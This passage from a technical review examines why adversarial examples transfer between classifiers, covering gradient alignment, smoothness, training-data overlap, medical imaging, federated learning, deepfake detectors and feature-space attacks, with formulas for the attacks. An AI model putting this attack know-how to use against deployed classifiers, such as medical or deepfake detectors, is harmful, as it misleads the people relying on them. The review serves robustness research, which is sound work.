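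These correlations connect alignment with transfer but not overlap with alignment, since every pair had the same overlap. The alignment between two classifiers of the same type is more informative about overlap:

| Type of classifier | Cosine, weak regularisation | Cosine, strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 | 0.47 |
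| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 |

For every type except the neural network, training has a single best solution, so two classifiers trained on the same images would be identical and have a cosine of 1. For these types, any cosine below 1 comes from training on different images from the same distribution. Sample overlap can therefore matter a great deal, but mainly for models that fit the details of their training set. For the weakly regularised linear support vector machine, a direct attack caused an error rate of 96% and a transferred one only 9%. With strong regularisation, the figures were 19% and 14%. Attacks from strongly regularised surrogates also transferred about as well when the surrogates had only a fifth of the images to train on.

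Gradient alignment cannot be computed for random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. Attacks made on the other classifiers with a budget of 1 still raised the forests' error rates to around 50%. In one tree, the label depended on whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Transferred attacks and refitted models

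Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, related attacks to transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a trained model to a new task, often by fitting a new final layer. They defined two measures of how well an attack transfers from model f₁ to model f₂. Let δ₁ be the attack made on f₁, δ₂ the attack made on f₂ itself, and ℓ a measure of how far the outputs move. Then

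$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\ell(f_2(x), f_2(x+\delta_1))}{\ell(f_2(x), f_2(x+\delta_2))}\right]$$

One measure of transfer is the effect of the transferred attack divided by the effect of the direct attack, averaged over images. For small perturbations and models with a single output, this equals the average absolute value of the cosine between the gradients of the two models' outputs.

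The other measure, α₂, concerns the direction in which the outputs move. Let Δ₁₁ be the change that δ₁ causes in the outputs of f₁, and Δ₁₂ the change it causes in those of f₂, each rescaled to length 1. Then

$$\alpha_2 = \left\|\mathbb{E}_x\left[\Delta_{11}\,\Delta_{12}^\top\right]\right\|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. α₂ is high if a given change in the first model's outputs goes with the same change in the second model's outputs on every image.

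Two simple models that each take a single number x as input show why both measures are needed. One computes x², and the other computes x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. On inputs between −1 and 1, an attack on either model works fully on the other, so α₁ = 1. But moving x away from zero raises both outputs when x is positive, and raises one while lowering the other when x is negative. These effects cancel, so α₂ = 0, and no rescaling turns one model into the other. On inputs between 0 and 2, the models are identical and both measures are 1, so what two models share depends partly on the inputs used to compare them.

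Liang and colleagues then ask how closely the source model f_S can imitate the target model f_T after an affine refit, a map g that multiplies the outputs by a matrix and adds constants. The gradient matching distance is the smallest gap that any such refit leaves between the gradients of the two models. Their first theorem states that

$$\min_g \|\nabla f_T - \nabla(g \circ f_S)\| = \|\nabla f_T\|\sqrt{1-\kappa}$$

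where κ lies between 0 and 1. The largest influences on κ are the quantities behind α₁ and α₂, and the rest comes from weaker directions of attack. For models with one output and a single image, κ is the squared cosine of the two gradients, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves √0.75, or 87%, of the target's gradient unmatched. Attacks can therefore transfer fairly well between models that are far from interchangeable.

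The second theorem goes from gradients to outputs. Let h be the difference between f_T and the refit of f_S that best matches its outputs, and h′ the difference for the refit that best matches its gradients. Then

$$\frac{1}{2B^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\|h\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}_{D_1}\|\nabla h'\|^2 + \beta^2 \max(B-\tau,\,0)^2$$

D is the distribution of the target task's inputs, B is the radius of the region they occupy, and β limits how quickly the gradients of h and h′ can change. D₁ is some distribution within a Wasserstein distance τ of D, which means that moving D's probability an average distance of at most τ can turn it into D₁. The theorem needs D₁ because recovering a difference in outputs from a difference in gradients requires adding up the gradients along a path that may leave the region where the data lie. A similar inequality holds in the other direction.

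The theorem compares two trained models around one distribution. Their training sets do not appear in it, so τ is not a distance between those sets, and training data can affect the result only by changing the models. The theorem also assumes small perturbations, affine refitting and smooth differences between the models. In practice, fine-tuning often changes every layer, which can repair mismatches that an affine refit cannot.

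In one experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the training data by training five ResNet-18 source models on parts of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of vehicles and animals. The target was another ResNet-18, trained only on the vehicles in STL-10, a similar collection of photographs. They generated adversarial examples against each source model, tested them on the target, and separately fine-tuned each source model on the target task.

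| Share of vehicles in the source data | Accuracy after fine-tuning | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 45.7% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.1% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.6% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.8% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Going from only animals to only vehicles raised α₁ by just 0.048. α₂ more than doubled, and most of its rise came when the first vehicles were added. This would be expected if a source model can disturb the target without sharing any classes with it, but needs shared classes for its outputs to move in a matching direction. However, the experiment changes the images and labels together, so it can't separate their effects. α₁ was also only weakly correlated with the loss after fine-tuning (−0.06).

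Differences were larger for text. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on film reviews, Yelp reviews, news topics and fake-news detection, and attacked a copy trained on film reviews from IMDB. α₁ was 0.65 for Yelp, 0.58 for the other film reviews, 0.29 for news topics and 0.15 for fake news. Yelp reviews are mostly not about films, but the task is also to tell positive opinions from negative ones. Sharing a task may therefore have mattered more than sharing a subject, although the film reviews scored higher than Yelp when the attacks ran in the opposite direction.

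In another experiment, they trained source models with different architectures on all of CIFAR-10. Attacks made on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 had an α₁ of 0.32 on LeNet, a small early network, and 0.61 on ResNet-50. That range is about six times as wide as the one produced by changing the share of vehicles, though the two experiments used different STL-10 models and ran the attacks in opposite directions.

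### Shifted training data and smoothness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that a surrogate trained on a sufficiently different distribution D′ will probably align less well with a target model trained on D than a surrogate also trained on D. They tested this with a ResNet-18 surrogate, altering its CIFAR-10 training images or labels in four ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match, and Cutout blanks out part of an image. Label smoothing changes only the labels, training the model to be less than certain of the correct class.

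All four alterations lowered alignment on CIFAR-10, and stronger alterations generally lowered it more. The error rates below are for attacks with a budget of 8/255 on a VGG-16 trained on unaltered data. Attacks made with a surrogate also trained on unaltered data produced an error rate of 71.4%.

| Alteration of the surrogate's data | Error rate, mildest version | Error rate, strongest version |
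|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 27.6% |
| CutMix | 37.6% | 15.7% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Cutout, which changes only the images, reduced alignment the least, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shift in the labels matters more than a shift in the images. This agrees with the argument that a feature's usefulness depends on its correlation with the label. But label smoothing is hard to explain this way. It doesn't change which features predict which class, yet in one comparison it cut the cosine similarity with VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. This may be because the loss gradient combines the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, and smoothing evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Alignment would then fall even if the two models used the same features.

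These shifts are also artificial. The surrogate and the target learned from the same photographs, which were altered for one of the two models. Two groups that collected their own photographs would produce different kinds of shift.

A surrogate whose gradients align better with the target's can still produce attacks that transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 target trained with Mixup, using one surrogate also trained with Mixup and another trained on unaltered data. The Mixup surrogate's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target's, compared with 0.038 for the other surrogate. But its attacks caused a lower error rate (54% versus 69%) and had less targeted success (16% versus 37%). Matching the target's training did help when the target had been trained to resist attacks.

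Zhang and colleagues explain such cases by smoothness, or how slowly a model's gradient changes with the image. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is lower for smoother models. The first-order formula uses the gradient at the original image, but if the surrogate's gradient turns sharply within the budget, an attack that follows it step by step can end up in a direction that works only on the surrogate. Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

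The relative importance of gradient alignment and smoothness depends on the perturbation budget. Across the surrogates that Zhang and colleagues tried on VGG-16, the correlation between alignment and the error rate fell from 0.92 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and the error rate rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Together, the two factors accounted for about 90% of the variation in error rates. A study that uses a large budget may therefore find a weak effect of overlap partly because alignment at the original image matters less at large budgets.

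### Changing alignment without changing the overlap

The trade-off between alignment and smoothness could also explain why training a surrogate to resist attacks helps transfer only up to a point. Training against larger attacks gradually lowers a model's alignment with ordinary models, while training against small ones already provides most of the gain in smoothness. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested targeted attacks on ImageNet models with a budget of 16/255. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with one trained against perturbations of L2 norm 0.1 raised the success rate from 40% to 79% on VGG-16 and from 4% to 33% on the transformer ViT. They attribute the improvement to features that slightly robust networks share with all the ordinary networks they tested.

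Greater robustness doesn't reliably make a model a better surrogate, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to direct attacks and found no consistent correlation between that resistance and transfer. All 68 models had defences, so the study didn't test the effect of slight robustness.

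Alignment can also rise without any change to the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate with two penalties, one on how strongly the outputs respond to the input and one on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The surrogate's gradient cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 rose from 0.141 to 0.219, and the error rate at 8/255 rose from 71% to 97%. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) took the opposite approach, penalizing the cosine between models' gradients during training so that an attack on one would not fool the other. This is stronger evidence that alignment itself causes transfer than a correlation would be.

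The ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 learned from the same images and labels, yet their gradients were mostly different. The cosine of 0.141 is well above chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But by the L2 formula, an attacker using one model's gradient against the other would need a perturbation about seven times as large as in a direct attack.

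One might expect more, since in theory the data distribution fixes the gradient. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image x satisfies

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Two perfect classifiers for the same distribution would have identical gradients wherever the distribution determines the class probabilities. But photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the data barely constrain how the probabilities should change in directions that lead out of it, so architecture and random starting weights can affect the gradient there. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned surrogates to bring their gradients closer to that of log p(x | y), and attacks made with these surrogates transferred better. Wang and colleagues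 count this among several methods that improve transfer by aligning gradients or distributions. A surrogate trained in the usual way evidently learns only part of the information about other models that an attacker could get from its data.

Gradient alignment at the original image sometimes predicts transfer poorly. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), its correlation with the damage done by transferred attacks was only 0.20 across a handful of model pairs. Two of the targets were no more aligned with the surrogates than random directions would be, yet the attacks still affected them. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) suggests measuring alignment along the whole attack instead. It tested attacks that randomly resize the image at each step, using ImageNet models. Whether resizing changed the outcome for an image had almost no association with alignment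 at the original image (0.02), but a modest one with alignment averaged over the ten steps (0.22). The models' training data did not vary, but the result also matters for studies of overlap, because two surrogates with equal alignment at the original image can still diverge as the attack proceeds.

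## The same classes learned from different images

Researchers can vary sample overlap on its own by splitting one dataset at random and training surrogates on different parts. The classes and the distribution stay the same, and only the individual images change. Szegedy and colleagues did this with halves of MNIST and small networks. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) did it with much larger networks and three kinds of medical image.

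### Random halves of medical datasets

Bortsova and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy (a form of eye damage) in retina photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in microscope images. They split each training collection in half so that no patient had images in both halves. Each half contained about 39,000 retina photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 microscope images. The target model learned from one half. The surrogates learned from the same half, from all of the other half, or from only 50% of the other half.

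All these networks started from random weights and used either the Inception-v3 or the Densenet-121 architecture. The perturbation budget was 1% of the intensity range, about 2.5/255, the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

The researchers measured the target's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means that the model ranks every such pair the wrong way round. The lower the AUC under attack, the better the attack transferred. These are averages over the two architectures and two attacks, projected gradient descent and its single-step version:

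| Surrogate | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
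| Different architecture, half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, attacks made with a surrogate trained on the target's images lowered the target's AUC by 0.42 in ophthalmology, 0.27 in radiology and 0.46 in pathology. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on the other half of the data lowered it by 0.30, 0.19 and 0.20. They were about 30% less effective in ophthalmology and radiology and 57% less effective in pathology, although both surrogates were trained on about the same number of images from the same distribution. Each figure comes from only one surrogate per architecture and training set, but training on the target's images made the attacks stronger for both architectures and both attack methods in all three fields.

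This effect is larger than the shared-feature argument predicts for sample overlap. The networks probably relied partly on patterns specific to their own training images, much as the weakly regularised classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* did.

When the architectures differed, changing the images as well made a clear difference only in ophthalmology, where the attack's effect fell from 0.31 to 0.20. In radiology it fell from 0.11 to 0.10 and in pathology from 0.16 to 0.13. These two drops may be small because different architectures fit different details even of the same images, which leaves little transfer for a change of images to remove. This doesn't explain ophthalmology, where changing the images reduced the effect by about a third whether or not the architectures differed.

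Changing only the architecture reduced the effect by 26% in ophthalmology, 59% in radiology and 65% in pathology. Architecture therefore mattered about as much as the choice of images in ophthalmology, twice as much in radiology and slightly more in pathology.

The size of the surrogate's training set can matter more than overlap. In ophthalmology, replacing the target's images in the surrogate's training set with an equal number of others reduced the effect of same-architecture attacks by 0.12. Halving the number of those other images reduced it by a further 0.19, although overlap was zero both times. In pathology, where the halved set still had 74,000 images, halving made no difference. Halving probably mattered in ophthalmology because the retina networks were still short of data, so a surrogate trained on fewer photographs was a worse classifier.

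### Pretraining and small training sets

Developers of medical systems often start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Bortsova and colleagues repeated the attacks with such networks. They also trained targets on a tenth of the first half (about 4,000 retina photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 microscope images) and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of the other half. The table gives the target's AUC before and after the attack when both models had the same architecture.

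| Target's medical images | Starting weights of both models | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the surrogate's | Random | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Same as the surrogate's | From ImageNet | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Small separate set | Random | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
| Small separate set | From ImageNet | 0.88 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.73 |

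In ophthalmology, adversarial examples transferred far better between two pretrained networks that shared no retina photographs than between two randomly initialised networks trained on the same ones. But both pretrained networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and including its roughly 1.3 million photographs, their sample overlap was about 97%. Counting only the images for the final task, as is usual, can therefore be badly misleading.

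Pretraining helped attacks only when both models were pretrained. When a randomly initialised surrogate attacked a pretrained target with the same architecture and the same retina photographs, the target's AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.80. In pathology, where pretraining did not improve accuracy, it weakened attacks between the larger models. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks retain more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the new task, and that attacks exploit what the networks retain.

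They advise developers of medical systems to rely less on public training data, because an outside attacker cannot train a surrogate on private scans. The results with random starting weights support this advice. But if a clinic adapted a pretrained network to its own 4,000 retina photographs, keeping the photographs private would give it little protection, at least against an attacker who started from the same ImageNet weights.

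Attacks had little effect on the randomly initialised targets with small training sets. This means little in ophthalmology, where the target's AUC of 0.61 was already close to guessing. In pathology, however, the target with the small training set reached an AUC of 0.81, and the attack lowered it by only 0.03. The same kind of attack lowered the AUC of a target trained on ten times as many images by 0.20. A network trained on few images may depend more on patterns peculiar to them, which a surrogate trained on other images would not learn.

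### Partial overlap at constant size

Richards and colleagues avoided the problem of training-set size by giving every model exactly half of a dataset. Depending on how they chose the halves, the surrogate and the target shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images from the classes they had in common. Both models always had the same architecture. The correlation between the share of images in common and the success of the attack varied widely:

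| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 200 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 200 |

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 means attacks tended to work better when the models shared fewer images. However, Richards and colleagues also varied the number of shared classes in the same experiment, and each correlation pools all levels of class overlap. On CIFAR-10, the number of shared classes correlated more strongly with success (0.66), so the correlation for images could partly reflect an uneven pattern across classes.

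The correlation was high on the two datasets that the networks trained on longest. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Longer training and fewer images per class both give a network more opportunity to fit the details of individual images, so the results are consistent with the idea that sample overlap matters mainly for memorised detail. Richards and colleagues did not test this, and the experiments differed in other ways, including the number of classes and the networks used.

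The large budget, thirty times that of the medical study, may also have hidden part of the effect.

### An attacker with part of the training data

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train a copy of a model on their own data. A server averages the copies into a global model and sends it back for another round. This lets a company train a model on its customers' data without collecting it. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, considered clients who behave normally during training and later train a surrogate on their data.

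Li and colleagues distributed CIFAR-10 randomly among 100 clients, each with 500 images, and trained a ResNet-50 on this data as the target. The attacker pooled the images of some clients and trained a surrogate on them in the ordinary way, without averaging. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They measured the transfer rate, which is the share of the surrogate's successful adversarial examples that also fooled the target, counting only images that both models had originally classified correctly.

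On ResNet-50, the transfer rate was around 3% when the attacker had the data of one or two clients. It reached 90% with 20 clients, a fifth of the training data, but was only 72% with all 100. On a smaller convolutional network, the rate rose from 50% with 20 clients to 57% with all of them.

Li and colleagues propose that a surrogate trained on few images is inaccurate, so its decision boundaries differ greatly from the target's. Once the surrogate has enough images, they suggest, the main remaining difference is that only the target learned by averaging. They checked this by training the surrogate in the federated way too, and the transfer rate then kept rising with the number of clients, up to 99%.

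The rise at the start is therefore poor evidence for an effect of overlap. An attacker with one client's data has a sample overlap of 1%, but also has only 500 images to learn from. When Li and colleagues made up for the shortage with ImageNet pretraining and altered copies of the images, the transfer rate rose to 36% with one client's data and 48% with two, even though the attacker's share of the target's CIFAR-10 images had not changed.

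In another comparison, the surrogate learned from images that came from the same distribution as the target's training images but were not among them. Attacks were less successful than when the surrogate learned from the target's own training images. This agrees with the medical results, although Li and colleagues go further and call the real training data crucial. When the architectures matched, the medical surrogates still had 43% to 71% of their effect without any of the target's images.

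Transfer also varied when overlap was complete. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary surrogate on all of CIFAR-10 and changed only how they divided the same images among the target's clients. The transfer rate fell as the number of clients rose, with rank correlations of −0.63 for ResNet-50 and −0.83 for the smaller network. It also fell when each client had images from fewer classes. Two models trained on the same images can therefore still differ because of how those images were ordered and grouped during training.

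### Images from two search engines

A random split keeps the distribution the same, but an attacker who has to collect new images gets them from a different distribution. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a testbed for the second case. It varied dataset sources, model architecture and balance, which give DUMB its name. The tasks were to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women.

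For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, averaging about 14,000 images per set. They removed duplicates within each set, discarded about 1,900 unsuitable pictures by hand, and kept 5,000 images of each class, 3,500 of them for training. To vary the balance between classes, they used all 3,500 training images of one class and 3,500, 2,334, 1,500 or 875 of the other.

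Alecci and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on every combination, which gave 72 models. For each task, they made adversarial examples on each of the 24 models and tested them against all 24. They used seven attacks, most of them based on gradients, for a total of 12,096 tests.

Architecture had by far the clearest effect. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even when their images came from different search engines and their class balances differed. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as almost unsuccessful when the architectures differed, even if the models had learned from the same images. The most successful attack was TI-FGSM, which was designed for transfer. When the task was to tell men from women, it fooled the target on nearly 100% of images in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. These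 were presumably the four with matching architectures, two of which combine images from different sources.

Crude alterations to an image outperformed computed attacks most often when the surrogate and target had different architectures. Alecci and colleagues tested six such alterations, which require no surrogate, including blurring a picture and covering part of it with a black square. For each task, they made 336 comparisons, pairing every alteration with every computed attack under all eight conditions. The crude alterations did better in 79 comparisons for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women.

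The loss from a different source is harder to determine. Alecci and colleagues show the success rates for the eight conditions in charts, and their statistical test of the source compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. The two directions gave almost the same distribution of success rates for cats and dogs, although the printed test result for cats and dogs, p = 0.01, doesn't fit this description and may be a mistake. For men and women, the models trained on Google images were easier to fool. Because the sources are mismatched in both directions, the test can show that the two sources differ, but not how much an attacker loses by using the wrong one.

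The difference for men and women could also come from the target models' accuracy. At the most uneven class balance, the Google models had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of 0.82 to 0.89, and the Bing models had 0.85 to 0.92. Across tasks, attacks also transferred better where F1 scores were lower. They transferred poorly for bikes (0.96 to 0.99) and well for men and women (0.82 to 0.95). A model that often has low confidence in the correct class can be made to misclassify with a smaller perturbation. If one source yields harder images or a weaker target, the resulting change in attack success can be mistaken for an effect of overlap.

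Even an exact figure for the loss would not separate the effects of sample overlap and distribution overlap, because changing the source lowered both. Models with the same source and class balance learned from the same images, while models with different sources had few or no images in common. The medical results suggest that lower sample overlap alone could cause a sizeable loss. Isolating the effect of distribution would require a second set of images from the same search engine. Attacks from surrogates trained on that set could then be the baseline for attacks from surrogates trained on the other source's images.

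Three features of the testbed probably make the source of the images seem less important than it could be. The manual cleaning made the Bing and Google sets more alike. Alecci and colleagues describe the training as fine-tuning, so the models presumably shared their pretraining. They also chose the strength of each attack separately, allowing up to 0.3 for most attacks if the altered images passed a fairly loose test of similarity. Still, the results are evidence against the strong form of the claim, because changing the architecture reduced transfer far more than changing the image collection did.

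### Different proportions of the same classes

The effect of class balance in the testbed depended on which class the attacker started from. Alecci and colleagues tested TI-FGSM on pictures of men and women. When the target had been trained on four times as many pictures of one class as the other, attacks on the rarer class succeeded whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but getting the target to misclassify the common class as the rare one was extremely difficult. Much of this effect comes from the target's own bias rather than from what the two models share, because a model trained mostly on pictures of women will tend to classify unclear images as women. The unbalanced models also had fewer training images, 4,375 compared with 7,000.

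Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to derive the effect of class proportions mathematically. In their setting, the attacker and the victim are two clients who start each round from the same global model and then train it on their own data. Let d_t be the distance between the two clients' weights after t steps, and p_A(c) and p_V(c) the shares of class c in the attacker's and the victim's data. Each step can increase the distance to at most

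$$d_{t+1} \le b\,d_t + \eta\,G_t \sum_c |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|$$

Here η is the learning rate, G_t is the largest gradient, and b is a factor that depends on how fast gradients change with the weights. Since the clients start from the same weights, d_0 is zero. If the loss can change by at most ι per unit of distance between weights, then after m steps the losses of the two models on an adversarial example x′ satisfy

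$$|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')| \le \iota\,\eta \sum_c |p_A(c) - p_V(c)| \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l\,G_{m-1-l}$$

The printed version omits the absolute values around the differences in class shares, without which the sum would always be zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. If the attacker has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the victim has 80% dogs, the sum of the absolute differences is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the proportions are identical, the bound is zero, so an example that raises the attacker's loss raises the victim's by the same amount.

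The bound accounts only for differences in class proportions, because its derivation assumes that images within a class follow the same distribution for both clients. Two clients with equal proportions of cats and dogs would have a bound of zero even if one had photographs and the other had drawings. The bound is also an upper limit, so a larger difference in proportions raises the limit without necessarily increasing the difference between the losses.

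Xiong and colleagues measured the gap in loss between clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The gap grew with the difference in class proportions, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. Yet the difference in proportions barely affected the attacks. Models without a defence classified fewer than 1% of attacked images correctly, whether the clients had the same class proportions or very uneven ones. The clients make only three passes over their own data before the next averaging, so their models remain similar. With 100 attack steps and a budget of 8/255, almost every attack also succeeded, so any effect of class proportions could not be seen.

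### Changing the attacked images instead

The distribution of the attacked images is different from that of the training images, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the DUMB scheme to five detectors that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. They used three attacks with a perturbation budget of 9/255: projected gradient descent, its single-step version FGSM, and FPBA, which also targets the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on.

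| Attacked images | Attack made on | Projected gradient descent | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The target itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Another detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF | The target itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF | Another detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

All five detectors tested by Serrano and colleagues, including those used as surrogates, learned from FaceForensics++, so the training overlap was complete in every test. In the attacks they call cross-dataset, only the attacked faces came from Celeb-DF. They nevertheless treat these attacks as cases in which the attacker and the defender have different data, which would mean that a different dataset reduces the success of attacks from another detector by 7 to 23 percentage points.

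Something other than transfer was responsible for the drop, because attacks that used the target's own gradients also succeeded less often. With projected gradient descent, their success rate fell from 99.6% to 65.1%. On Celeb-DF images, attacks made on another detector succeeded slightly more often than attacks made on the target. The detectors' ordinary mistakes also affect the figures, because Serrano and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the detector gets the image wrong. Without attacks, the detectors' average AUC was 0.95 on FaceForensics++ and 0.80 on Celeb-DF.

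The effect of a defence also depended on which images were attacked. When Serrano and colleagues added adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent to the training data, the average success of attacks made on a model with the same architecture fell from 86% to 20% on FaceForensics++ images but rose from 53% to 58% on Celeb-DF images. So how easily a model can be fooled depends partly on whether the image resembles the model's training data, even when the surrogate's training data stays the same.

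The same problem affects the comparison of Bing and Google. For each surrogate, Alecci and colleagues made one set of attacked images from the test images of its own source and used it against all 24 targets. When the surrogate and target had different sources, the target was therefore tested on images from a source it had not trained on. Its ordinary mistakes on these images could make the attack look more successful and hide some of the loss from lower overlap. Attacking images from both sources, and counting only those that the target had classified correctly before the attack, would separate the two effects.

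## Partly shared and nested label sets

An attacker who has to collect images also has to guess the target model's classes. The attacker might guess most classes correctly and get a few wrong, or might have a public model with 1,000 narrow classes when the target model sorts images into 15 broad ones. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained models for both situations. Richards and colleagues varied the number of shared classes and the number of shared images step by step. The two groups' results look contradictory, partly because they measured different things.

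### Ten shared classes and no shared images

Inkawhich and colleagues built two subsets of ImageNet, A and B, with 15 classes each. Ten classes occur in both: fish, bird, lizard, snake, spider, dog, cat, insect, boat, and car or truck. Only A has turtles, big game, glassware, trains and fungi, and only B has crabs, small game, musical instruments, computers and fruit. Each class merges five original ImageNet classes, except spider, which merges three. A and B build the ten shared classes from different original classes, so they have no images in common there.

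Label overlap is therefore two thirds and sample overlap is zero, but concept overlap is high. A's dogs include collies and malamutes, while B's include Border collies and Siberian huskies. A DenseNet-121 trained on B correctly classified 88% of A's test images from the shared classes, compared with 96% of B's own.

The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the target always a DenseNet-121. The researchers attacked test images that came from the ten shared classes and that both models had classified correctly. They aimed each image at each of the nine other shared classes. The attack took ten steps of 2/255, with the total perturbation limited to 16/255.

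Their output-layer attack is a targeted version of the momentum method that won the 2017 contest. It lowers the loss L for the chosen class while keeping a running average of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y_{\text{tgt}})}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y_{\text{tgt}})\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Averaging makes the path depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities at any one step.

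### The feature distribution attack

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the alternative, a feature-space attack. The attacker freezes the surrogate and trains a small classifier on the output f_ℓ(x) of one hidden layer ℓ. This classifier separates one class c, such as birds, from everything else by estimating p(y = c | f_ℓ(x)), the probability that the output came from a picture of class c. The attacker must train a separate classifier for each layer and class, using the surrogate's own data.

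Let h_ℓ be the layer's output for the original image and h′_ℓ its output for the altered one. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

$$J_\ell(\delta) = p(y_{\text{tgt}} \mid h'_\ell) + \eta\,\frac{\|h'_\ell - h_\ell\|_2}{\|h_\ell\|_2}$$

The first term is high when the layer's output resembles that of the chosen class. The second term rewards large changes to the layer in any direction. Its weight η is small (0.00001 for ResNet-50), so this term should matter mainly once the probability is close to 1 and its gradient has almost vanished.

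*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* extends the attack to N layers at once, with weights λ_ℓ that add up to 1, and can also include the surrogate's final prediction:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\,J_\ell(\delta) - \gamma\,H(f(x+\delta), y_{\text{tgt}})$$

H is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and γ is its weight. The researchers chose the layers by testing each one alone on held-out images, keeping the best, and then repeatedly adding whichever other layer helped most, up to five layers.

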